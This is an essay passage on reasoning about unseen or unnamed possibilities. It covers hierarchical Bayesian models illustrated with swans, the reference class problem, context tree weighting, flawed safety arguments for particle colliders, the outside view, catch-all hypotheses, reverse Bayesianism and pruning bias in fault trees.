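Neural networks have no explicit levels for bags and stacks, but some also learn general patterns early. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tracked how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, learned verbs during training. They compared verbs like "give", which take a recipient after "to the", with verbs like "walk", which take a destination. The model's predictions began to differ between these classes 50 training steps before they differed between verbs of the same class. For another pair of classes, both differences appeared at the same time. A simple program that counted the words following each verb showed the opposite order, so the early abstraction is not just a feature of the text. In *Developmental approach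 reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) found a similar order in models trained on an artificial grammar, which applied general patterns too widely at first and narrowed them later.

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, gave small language models made-up sentences in which each noun always went with the same shape word, while the colour and texture words varied. Kemp and colleagues' model recovered this regularity from the same text. The language models chose the right shape word for every noun they had seen, but for new nouns they were right only 51 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

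Cacioli concludes that the models had not formed an overhypothesis, but this test can't establish that. As described, it gives no example of the new kind of object, so n is zero and the marble formula would favour neither shape word. A learner with a perfect overhypothesis would also score 50%. A better test would show one example of the new kind and ask about the next. Another of Cacioli's results is more informative. In a text where some nouns had a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape, the models were right 98 to 100% of the time with the familiar sentence pattern and 14 to 24% of the time with only the noun. This suggests that they had learned which kind of word fits each sentence pattern but little about the nouns themselves.

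### Colours that are not on the list

If the overall proportions b give a colour zero probability, the marble formula also gives it zero in every bag where it hasn't appeared, including unopened bags. Adding a level has only moved the problem of the missing category to the overall proportions. Kemp and colleagues avoided it in the children's experiment by allowing ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, more than the training objects used. They call this the key step in applying the model. In Teh's model, the most general level spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 17,964 words, and a word outside that vocabulary gets zero probability in any context. Blei and colleagues' tree can always grow another branch, but every branch draws on the same 1,539 words.

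A modeller can add an entry for "a colour not seen before" at the top level, as De Morgan did for species. If this entry has an overall proportion of 1 in 1,000 and a is still 0.1, the probability that the next European swan has such a colour is about 1 in 2 million. On the unvisited river, it is 1 in 1,000. The entry still depends on recognising a new colour as a colour. Kemp and colleagues make the same assumption about new shapes and textures. The entry would not help with a swan that was unusual in a way nobody had thought to record.

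A model can nevertheless appear to invent new categories. Kemp and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two meanings of "hypothesis space". The term can mean the hypotheses a learner is currently considering, which change as data come in. It can also mean every state of knowledge the learner could reach, given any data it might receive. The learner's design fixes this larger set from the start.

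An extended version of their own model illustrates the difference. It sorts categories into broader kinds, each with its own a and b, without being given the number of kinds. After two examples from each of four categories, it separated solid objects, which share a shape within each category, from substances, which share a material. It had no group for substances before the data arrived, but its prior already made one possible, because it allowed any number of kinds and gave a fifth category a 1 in 9 chance of starting a new one. By contrast, a model cannot learn to expect a colour that has no entry at its top level, however often that colour appears, unless someone redesigns the model.

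## Which level of generality should be trusted?

The hierarchical model assigned a probability of 1 in 10 to the first swan in a new population being black, and about 1 in 20,000 to the next European swan being black. For a coast that nobody has visited, someone has to decide which figure applies, and the two differ by a factor of about 2,000.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency we use to judge a new one, and every new case belongs to many such sets. John Venn discussed it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite predictions for an Englishman with tuberculosis.

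In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. For Venn's patient, that would be English people with tuberculosis who had already moved to Madeira. If too few had moved to give reliable statistics, the rule gives no answer, because neither of the two remaining classes lies inside the other.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle of this kind about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the attendees were former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if we class him with all the attendees, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

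These counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers if no one were both, but only ten people paid, so one payer was both a scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. The three percentages don't show how the classes overlap. If eleven people had paid, the counts would fit either answer.

### Does the problem affect only frequencies?

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class of cases, and that the main rival views face versions of it. If probability is a physical tendency, we must specify which set-up has the tendency. Those who treat it as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs fit together, but Hájek objects that this doesn't explain why anyone should let probabilities guide their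 decisions.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The probability that Alfred paid given that he is Canadian is then a different quantity from the probability that he paid given that he was a scout, so the two no longer contradict each other. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which one to use in practice.

The same dispute has come up in medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller suggested interpreting a patient's risk as a degree of belief, partly to avoid such problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that Fuller misidentifies the problem and so doesn't solve it. That seems right, because a doctor with a degree of belief about a patient still has to decide which earlier patients to base it on.

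### Close fit or many cases

An insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year has no past customers exactly like her. It therefore has to include people who differ from her in some ways, and the death rate it finds depends on which differences it ignores. Narrowing the class makes its members more like Alice but leaves fewer of them to estimate from.

Suppose herons make up 10% of the birds on a coast but 16% of those in one estuary. An ornithologist who uses 1,000 sightings from the whole coast will get a figure close to 10%, which is about 6 percentage points too low for the estuary. An estimate from the estuary's sightings alone is right on average, but with only 12 sightings its typical error is nearly 11 points. It becomes more accurate than the coast-wide figure at about 37 sightings. But the ornithologist can't calculate this threshold without knowing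 how much the estuary differs from the coast.

A large class can also be based on the wrong feature. The historian John Hope Franklin was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most attendants but few members were black. A white woman handed Franklin, who was black, her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so his clothes would have been much better evidence than his race of whether he worked there.

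Taleb thinks people usually generalize too narrowly. In *On the Plumage of Birds* he complains that we learn "the precise, not the general". After the First World War, he writes, the French built the Maginot Line along the route of the previous German invasion, and Hitler's army went around it. He says people likewise learned from the September 11 attacks to avoid tall buildings and a particular kind of terrorist, but not that some events are largely unpredictable.

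The history fits Taleb's lesson less neatly than he suggests. The German army came through Belgium in 1914, while the strongest part of the Maginot Line ran along the border with Germany. French commanders expected the next attack to come through Belgium and sent their best forces there, but the main German thrust came through the Ardennes forest to the south. They were too confident about a specific route, as he says. But they could not have used "expect to be surprised" to decide where to put their troops, and to find a more general lesson that helped, they would have had to choose among many possible generalisations.

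### What a large number of predictions can settle

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes easier for anyone who makes many predictions. A hospital might have two models that predict each patient's risk of readmission. Both match the recorded readmission rates for every group anyone has checked, such as men, women and people over 70. Yet for one patient in twenty, the first model gives a much higher risk than the second.

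The hospital can treat these patients as a new reference class. Suppose the first model gives them an average risk of 30%, the second 10%, and 28% of them returned. The second model's estimate is too low, and correcting it lowers that model's average squared error, the Brier score. The hospital can then repeat the process with another class on which the models disagree. Each correction lowers a score that can't fall below zero, so the process must end, leaving two models that rarely disagree by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that around 34,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, are enough to make two reasonably good models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of patients.

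The method does not determine the right probability for any individual patient. It also needs outcomes from the class of cases where the models disagree. Two models of swan colour can agree about every coast in Europe but give probabilities that differ by a factor of 2,000 for a coast nobody has visited. Until someone goes there, no record can show which model is wrong.

### Averaging over the levels

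Instead of choosing one level, we can use several and give each a weight:

P(next) = w₁ × P₁(next) + w₂ × P₂(next) + …

The weights add up to 1. After each observation, we update them by Bayes' theorem, treating each level as a hypothesis, so a level that predicts well gains weight at the expense of the others.

The difficulty is that there may be a huge number of ways to divide the data. Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens (1995), in *The Context-Tree Weighting Method*, found an efficient way to average over all of them for a problem in data compression. They wanted to predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones without knowing how many of the preceding digits matter. Their algorithm, *context tree weighting*, works as follows:

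1. Put all the digits at the root of a tree. Divide them into those that followed a 0 and those that followed a 1, then divide each group by the digit before that, and continue to a fixed depth.
2. For each group, calculate the probability of its digits on the assumption that they all come from one source. This uses a pseudo-count of one half for each digit, so after *a* zeros and *b* ones the next digit is a 1 with probability (b + 1/2)/(a + b + 1).
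3. Work back from the deepest groups to the root. At each point where the tree divides, take the average of two numbers: the probability of the group's digits if we keep it whole, and the product of the averaged probabilities of its two branches. The deepest groups have no branches, so they keep the probability from step 2.
4. The number at the root is the probability of the whole sequence, averaged over every possible tree. To forecast the next digit, calculate how adding it would change this number.

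At a depth of five there are 458,330 possible trees, but the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting* (2012) describes the method as Bayesian averaging with more initial weight on simpler trees, because each division in a tree halves its initial weight. In a small example from Willems and colleagues, the sequence has seven digits and the deepest groups depend on the previous three. The sequence raises the weight on "the previous digit matters" from 50% to 58%.

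*Bayesian Context Trees* (Kontoyiannis, Mertzanis and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to sequences with more than two symbols and shows how to find the most probable trees as well as the average. It applies these methods to a recording of nerve impulses with about four million entries, using trees that can take into account up to 1,500 previous entries.

We can use the same recipe for swans if we divide them by region instead of by preceding digits. Suppose we have seen four white swans in Europe and four black ones in Australia. The probability of these observations is 0.0011 if all eight swans come from one source and 0.075, or 70 times as high, if each region has its own source. The eight birds therefore raise the weight on separate regions from one half to 70/71, or 98.6%. The probability that the next European swan is black is 50% if we pool the regions and 10% if we separate them,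 and the weighted average is 10.6%.

### The weight that European swans can't change

Now suppose the data are 200 white swans from Europe and no swans from Australia. Australia has no observations, so the algorithm gives its record a probability of 1. The probability of the whole record is then the same whether we separate the regions or pool them, so the weight on separate regions stays at one half. For the first Australian swan, the separate model gives black a probability of 50% and the pooled model gives it 0.25%. The average is about 25%, and almost all of it depends on the weight that the algorithm's designers gave to separate regions before there were any data.

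Another sensible default can give a very different answer. Kontoyiannis and colleagues recommend putting less initial weight on dividing a group when the division creates more branches, because more branches make the tree more complex. With two branches the weight is one half, as before, but with ten it is 1/512. If we follow this advice and divide the world into ten regions instead of two, the probability that the first Australian swan is black falls from 25% to 0.35%.

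The figures from the hierarchical model have the same weakness. Suppose we give a weight of 5% to "this coast has a new population" and 95% to "its swans are the same as Europe's". The probability that the first swan is black is then

0.05 × 1/10 + 0.95 × 1/20,000 = 0.5% + 0.005%, or about 0.5%

The 5% weight accounts for 99% of the forecast. The forecast would be about 0.1% with a weight of 1%, and 2% with a weight of 20%. Another 10,000 white swans in Europe would reduce the second probability from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in a million, but the forecast would still be 0.5%.

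One swan from the coast itself would be more informative. A black one would raise the weight on a new population from 5% to 99%, while a white one would lower it only to 4.5%, because white swans are common under both hypotheses.

Before anyone visits, the best evidence about the weight would be a record of other coasts. If 2 of the last 40 coasts that ornithologists surveyed had their own populations of some familiar bird, 5% would be a reasonable starting point. But choosing which coasts to count raises the reference class problem again, since coasts near Europe would probably give a lower figure and coasts on the other side of the world a higher one. Still, the record replaces an untested weight with a frequency that others can check and dispute.

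### When the model itself fails

The broadest level includes the possibility that the model itself fails. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2009) describes checking every line of a computer program, finding no errors and feeling sure that it will run, only to see it crash. Estimating the probability that the program works from how often such carefully checked programs have crashed gives a lower and probably better estimate than checking the lines alone. Tomasik also cites studies in which people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained some quantity, and about half of the ranges missed it.

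Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this idea to scientific reports that put the risk of a catastrophe extremely low. A report may calculate a probability of one in a billion, but that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

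where the vertical bar means "given". This is an average over two levels, as in the swan calculation. Suppose one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, so the risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likeliest explanation would be a mistake in the report.

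Flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never reach that point. They divide the ways an argument can fail into three:

- *Calculation.* NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.
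- *Model.* The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- *Theory.* Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within.

Engineers can reduce calculation errors by repeating the work, but Kelvin could have checked his arithmetic forever without finding the mistake.

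### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, such as by producing a form of matter that converts everything it touches. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, one analysis put the risk from such matter below 2 in a billion per year. It relied on evidence that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, apparently without destroying stars. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

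Five years after the collider started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are safe, because if it had been destroyed, nobody would be around to notice. After correcting for this effect, they calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

At the next machine, CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the main worry was black holes. *Probing the Improbable* praises the collider's safety analysis for offering three arguments in sequence. Any black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, which would make the cosmic-ray evidence apply to them. If they neither evaporate nor stay charged, the survival of dense stars shows that they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing,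 the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But they are unlikely to be fully independent, because one misunderstanding about gravity could undermine more than one of them.

The analysis itself gave no probability of disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, one of its two authors, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the overall risk can be that low only if the probability of disaster given a flaw is below 10^−36. No track record of scientific arguments could support a figure that small.

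Ord and colleagues also worked backwards from a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. A disaster would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so staying below that limit requires a probability of disaster below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody had justified such a low figure, and that the safety report should not settle the question.

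### Is the second probability only a guess?

One objection is that the answer depends on P(X|not A), which is a guess. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a guess of 1 in 10 puts the overall risk at 1 in 10,000, while a guess of 1 in a billion leaves the report's figure unchanged. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use.

They reply that even crude values change how we should read a very low estimate. Extra uncertainty could lower a risk as well as raise it, but when a report gives one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take reports at face value, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises a risk of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

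*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough figures more generally by comparing AI risk with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is also a choice, people have to work with imprecise and disputed expert estimates.

That justifies making a guess, but it doesn't make any particular guess reliable. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as the safety argument for colliders did. After Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it, its limit on the risk was about 2,000 times lower. If most flaws are like that one, P(X|not A) is far below one in a thousand. The formula is most useful for rejecting extreme confidence. It rules out claiming a probability of 10^−40, but it can't determine whether the right figure is one in a million or one in a billion.

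Once we set the safety argument aside, we can estimate P(X|not A) only from general knowledge about how often new experiments turn out to be dangerous, and that estimate needs a reference class too.

### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman is the best-known advocate of starting from a reference class. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* explains that a forecaster who takes the *inside view* works from the details of the case, while one who takes the *outside view* looks at how similar cases turned out.

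The standard example comes from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo. In the 1970s Kahneman was part of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and the members estimated that it would take 18 to 30 months. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished in eight years.

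The expert already knew this but hadn't used it when estimating the team's own progress. The example also shows why the outside view can help with events that nobody has imagined. Planners account only for the obstacles they think of, but the record of earlier teams includes delays from every cause, so we can use it to estimate the probability of serious trouble without predicting what the trouble will be.

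People disagree about how widely this method applies. A LessWrong post, *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, applied it to cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. It placed cryonics among things that promise eternal or very long life, noted that none had ever worked, and concluded that cryonics won't either. The post was equally dismissive of predictions that a new world is about to arrive, including one created by advanced technology.

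Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he objects to using "outside view" to end a discussion and rule out any further look at the details. He accepts that some evidence can justify stopping, such as a series of replicated experiments that address the exact question and find large effects. Experiments on how long people take to finish familiar tasks may meet that standard for those tasks, but they don't show that the same method works for inventions without close precedents.

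He also complains of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. A defender of cryonics can class it with medical techniques that once seemed absurd, such as heart transplants, and get a much higher estimate than the critic did. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, another LessWrong post, shows how easy this is with the example of a friend called Josh, who is male, likes jazz, was born in Germany and has a freckle on his toe. Each of these facts puts him in a different class. Because he has endless properties, someone who wants a particular answer can almost always find a class that gives it.

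Defenders of the outside view can answer that the inside view is at least as easy to manipulate, because a detailed story has many more parts to adjust. They can also ask forecasters to use classes with simple boundaries and to choose them before looking at the results. That makes cheating harder, but it doesn't show that a class is relevant. Grouping cases by visible features helps us predict an outcome only if those features are correlated with its hidden causes. Projects to write school curricula are probably delayed for similar reasons. Cryonics and religious promises of an afterlife both offer hope of surviving death, but whether a frozen brain can be repaired depends on physics and biology.

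Another response is to use several reference classes. *Multitudinous outside views* argues that there is no single outside view and discusses how to combine different ones. This again raises the problem of how to choose the weights. *Taboo “Outside View”* criticises people who collect several outside views, add an inside view if they feel expert enough, and average them with weights chosen by intuition. The post argues that forecasting tournaments have not shown that this procedure works, and that its good reputation comes from the narrower method Kahneman described.

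*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, an older exchange on the extropy-chat mailing list, discusses supposedly unprecedented events. One participant suggested treating past predictions of such events as a class and counting how many came true. The other replied that if a class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call it an outside view.

The count would still be evidence, much like the record of surveyed coasts, and anyone could check it. But the result would depend heavily on who is on the list. If the list includes every prophet who ever announced a new age, the success rate will be close to zero. Limiting it to people who described a physical mechanism that experts took seriously, such as the physicists who foresaw nuclear weapons, would raise the rate but leave far fewer cases.

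## How can one reason about possibilities one cannot name?

Ord and colleagues wanted to allow for a flaw in a collider's safety report. To do so, they needed the probability of disaster if the report's argument was wrong, which hardly anyone could estimate. The same problem arises whenever a list of explanations ends with "or something else". Philosophers call that last entry the *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the other listed possibilities is true. In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists include it among the hypotheses they consider, as a way of staying open-minded.

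The catch-all hypothesis, "something else", is harder to handle than De Morgan's entry for "species not yet seen". An ornithologist can recognize a new species and log it, but nobody can log "the true explanation is one I haven't thought of". One can follow Cromwell's rule and reserve 1% for the catch-all, but Bayes' theorem also requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. That probability has no definite value because the catch-all covers theories that nobody has stated.

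### The inspector and the test strips

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for a careless one. If she thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should now consider carelessness about three million times more probable than care.

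Suppose she had also reserved 1% for the catch-all and split the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. Its posterior depends on how likely five positives are if something else is going on:

| Probability of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 32 (every sequence of results equally likely) | 66% |
| 1 in a million | below 0.01% |

She has no basis for choosing a row, so she can't say how probable it is that the kitchen is careless.

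Shimony thought that the catch-all should get no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree, and they also leave open how probable the evidence is if the catch-all is true. In their *open-minded Bayesianism*, the inspector normally compares only the hypotheses on her list. The two missing numbers cancel, so the ratio of three million to one holds whatever they are.

She then thinks of a new hypothesis to explain the five positives, that contaminated test strips turn positive whatever they touch. She separates it from the catch-all, decides what prior she would have given it at the start, and updates it on the old results. Contaminated strips would make five positives certain, so if all three hypotheses get equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times more probable than a careless kitchen. If she considers contaminated strips a thousand times rarer than careless kitchens, contamination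 is only about three times more probable.

She can use this method to find which listed hypothesis is doing best, but not how probable it is that any of them is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that limit in order to leave room for new theories. The method also doesn't specify when to look for a new hypothesis, although a result that is very improbable under every listed one is a good reason to start. It covers only new explanations for kinds of observation already on the list, not new kinds of observation.

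*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another drawback. Under suitable conditions, an ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will eventually make almost the same predictions as that hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn's version loses this guarantee, because someone can keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to fit the data so far. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by not counting old data in favour of a new hypothesis, but then the five positives would no longer support the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated. The inspector would need new evidence, which she could get by dipping a strip in clean water.

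### When black joins the list

Someone is *unaware* of a possibility if they have not conceived of it. The inspector was at first unaware of contaminated strips, just as Zabell's traveller was unaware of the panda. Someone can also have *awareness of unawareness*, which means knowing that there may be possibilities they haven't conceived of.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed that a person who discovers a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. When evidence eliminates an outcome, Bayes' theorem scales up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism instead scales the old probabilities down in proportion to make room for a new outcome.

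Suppose a naturalist gives the next swan a probability of 0.90 of being white, 0.09 of being grey and 0.01 of being some other colour. Then somebody mentions black. Here are two ways to make room for it:

| | Before | Black takes half of "other" | Black gets 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Grey | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Black | not listed | 0.005 | 0.20 |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.008 |

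White remains ten times as probable as grey in both, so reverse Bayesianism allows either. It does not determine how probable black should be.

If black takes its share from "other", the entry meant for such cases, it can never start above 0.01, however plausible it seems once someone has mentioned it. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" and worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares. If each new colour takes half of what is left, the tenth starts at about 1 in 100,000. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by not giving the catch-all a number, but they concede that the problem returns once anyone gives it one.

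### When the old ratios should change

Keeping the old ratios makes sense if the new colour has no bearing on the old ones. But if the naturalist believes that a black and a white swan would have grey offspring, learning that black swans may exist should make grey more probable relative to white.

In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, your partner claims to be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now looks less probable relative to their being just good friends, because a party would explain the visit without an affair.

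The ratios can also change when a discovery only divides the old possibilities more finely. You are wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. Then you realise that the difficulty of the language matters too. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller therefore becomes more probable relative to a comedy, although you have added no new genre.

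Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can reply that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party, so the old proposition has not changed its probability. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this would rob the rule of most of its interest, since it would no longer govern the beliefs people care about. Defenders can also divide the change into two steps. You first add the party to your list and keep the old ratios, then revise them in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing seems to prompt the second step, since your friend has told you nothing further. In the cinema example, defenders can say that you should already have drawn the conclusion about thrillers. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you couldn't have, because you had not yet thought of difficulty as a way in which films differ.

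They conclude that the ratio between two old possibilities should stay the same when the new one is irrelevant to the comparison. They accept that the rule may be right in Karni and Vierø's original setting, where new possibilities exclude the old ones. The need for this relevance condition makes the rule much less useful as general guidance, because anyone applying it must first judge whether the discovery is relevant. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also relax the rule, allowing a discovery to rule out some possibilities that previously had a positive probability.

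### The singer and the coin

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) presents a harder problem. You are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord 50% each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to lower both equally, say to 40% each, leaving 20% for the other tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 50% to 60%.

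If you believe that the tails side of a fair coin always shows a lion, you give heads 50% and the lion 50%. If you then learn that some coins show Stonehenge on that side instead, heads should stay at 50%, and Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's, perhaps leaving the lion with 40% and Stonehenge with 10%.

The two cases have the same form. Before the discovery, "Bob" and "a tenant" were equivalent for you, and so were "the lion" and "tails". Yet we want to preserve the ratio of the landlord's probability to Bob's in the flat case, and of heads to tails in the coin case. Preserving every old ratio would give the other tenant and Stonehenge zero probability. Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on the rule can give the right answer in both cases, because the old probabilities don't distinguish them.

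Mahtani suggests that people have attitudes even to possibilities they have never consciously considered, and that these attitudes show in how they would react to learning of them. For example, discovering that Bob's flat had another tenant would mildly surprise you on a first visit, but astonish you if you had stayed there often. On this view you were never wholly ignorant of the possibility, and ordinary updating may be able to explain how your beliefs change when you learn of it.

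A hierarchical model can store such background knowledge more explicitly. For the coin, it would first divide the probability between heads and tails, then divide the probability of tails among the designs. For the singer, it would divide the probability among the people in the flat. But somebody still has to choose that structure, as with the levels in the swan example.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani by splitting the growth of awareness into two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. According to Roussos, we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism. This division is sensible because the difficulty in Mahtani's cases is deciding how the old possibilities correspond to the new ones.

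Another response defends the catch-all. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the case against catch-alls fails and that ordinary Bayesianism can handle growing awareness. On this view, a person who becomes aware of something gets better at telling apart possibilities that their beliefs already covered. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of a catch-all, because understanding "everything else" seems to require some grasp of "everything". They concede that people can have beliefs about very vague propositions, but deny that rationality requires everyone to have a catch-all. Even if de Canson is right, the inspector still doesn't know how likely five positives are under her catch-all.

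### Betting on birds without names

Species sampling avoids some of these difficulties because, as in Kingman's work, an observer can describe each outcome by whether it repeats an earlier one, and which. Suppose an ornithologist who knows no species has seen three birds, and the second and third were alike. She can describe the fourth as "a new one", "the same as the first" or "the same as the third". Schipper proves that bets on such outcomes can reveal a person's beliefs about novelty.

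Suppose the ornithologist values tickets that pay $1 if they win at their expected payout. If she follows the Pitman-Yor rule and thinks a fair price is 42.5 cents for "the fourth bird is new" and 16.25 cents for "the same as the first", her discount d must be 0.35 and her novelty weight θ must be 1, the values used earlier for the bird log. She has given a precise probability to seeing a new kind of bird without any idea of what it might look like.

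Schipper also shows that the De Morgan, Ewens and Pitman-Yor rules all satisfy reverse Bayesianism. In the bird log, one species was seen 200 times and another 20 times. Under the Pitman-Yor rule with d = 0.35, the common one is 199.65/19.65, or 10.2, times as probable as the rare one. When the ornithologist finds a 41st species, both probabilities fall by the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 10.2.

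Not every rule for new species keeps the ratios between known species' probabilities fixed as more species are discovered. In 1973 the philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed one that gives each known species a pseudo-count of λ/k, where k is the number of known species and λ is a constant. With λ = 40 and 40 known species, the pseudo-count is 1, so a species seen 20 times is 21/3, or 7, times as probable as one seen twice. With 80 known species, the pseudo-count is one half and the ratio rises to 20.5/2.5, or 8.2. Kuipers's rule also violates Kingman's version of exchangeability. But Schipper shows that exchangeability alone does not guarantee reverse Bayesianism, so the three rules satisfy it because of their other assumptions.

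These rules assume that finding a new species reveals nothing about the relative frequencies of the old ones, so Schipper's result does not refute the counterexamples. If the 41st species is a hawk that hunts terns, the ornithologist should probably expect fewer terns relative to gulls. Schipper accepts that people may reasonably abandon reverse Bayesianism when a discovery changes how they interpret what they already knew.

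### What people do with "all other problems"

In practice, people seem to give the catch-all too little probability. Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed participants a tree for a car that fails to start and asked them to estimate each branch's share of failures. The branches were battery, starting system, ignition, fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems".

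Other participants saw a tree that omitted the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. They should have added the full share of those branches to "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree gave the three branches 39% and "all other problems" 8%, for a total of 47%. Students who saw the shorter tree gave "all other problems" only 14% and assigned the rest to the visible branches. Experienced mechanics did better, but they gave it 22%, half the 44% implied by the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree.

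The comparison did not include a count of real breakdowns, so it shows that the two sets of answers were inconsistent but not which was closer to the truth. The mechanics must have known about the missing causes, such as ignition faults, but they did not fully allow for them when the diagram left them out.

Later researchers call this tendency to give too little probability to unlisted causes *pruning bias*. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* finds that people who know more about a subject are less biased but still don't fully adjust for the missing causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tests three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and put it under a visible one (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever made the tree to have listed everything important (credibility),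 which would not be much of a mistake if that person is usually reliable.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation in 1994, which they called *support theory*. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

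Breaking a description into specific cases usually increases its total support, because it reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook. On the shorter tree, "all other problems" therefore gets less support than "a faulty starter, a faulty ignition, vandalism or any other problem", though both cover the same failures.

This suggests listing more specific causes before judging what remains, but nobody can list causes they have never thought of, and a longer list can inflate an estimate. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more weight when the tree split it into two. Laplace's rule has a similar flaw, as the list of swan colours showed.

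### Learning from past surprises

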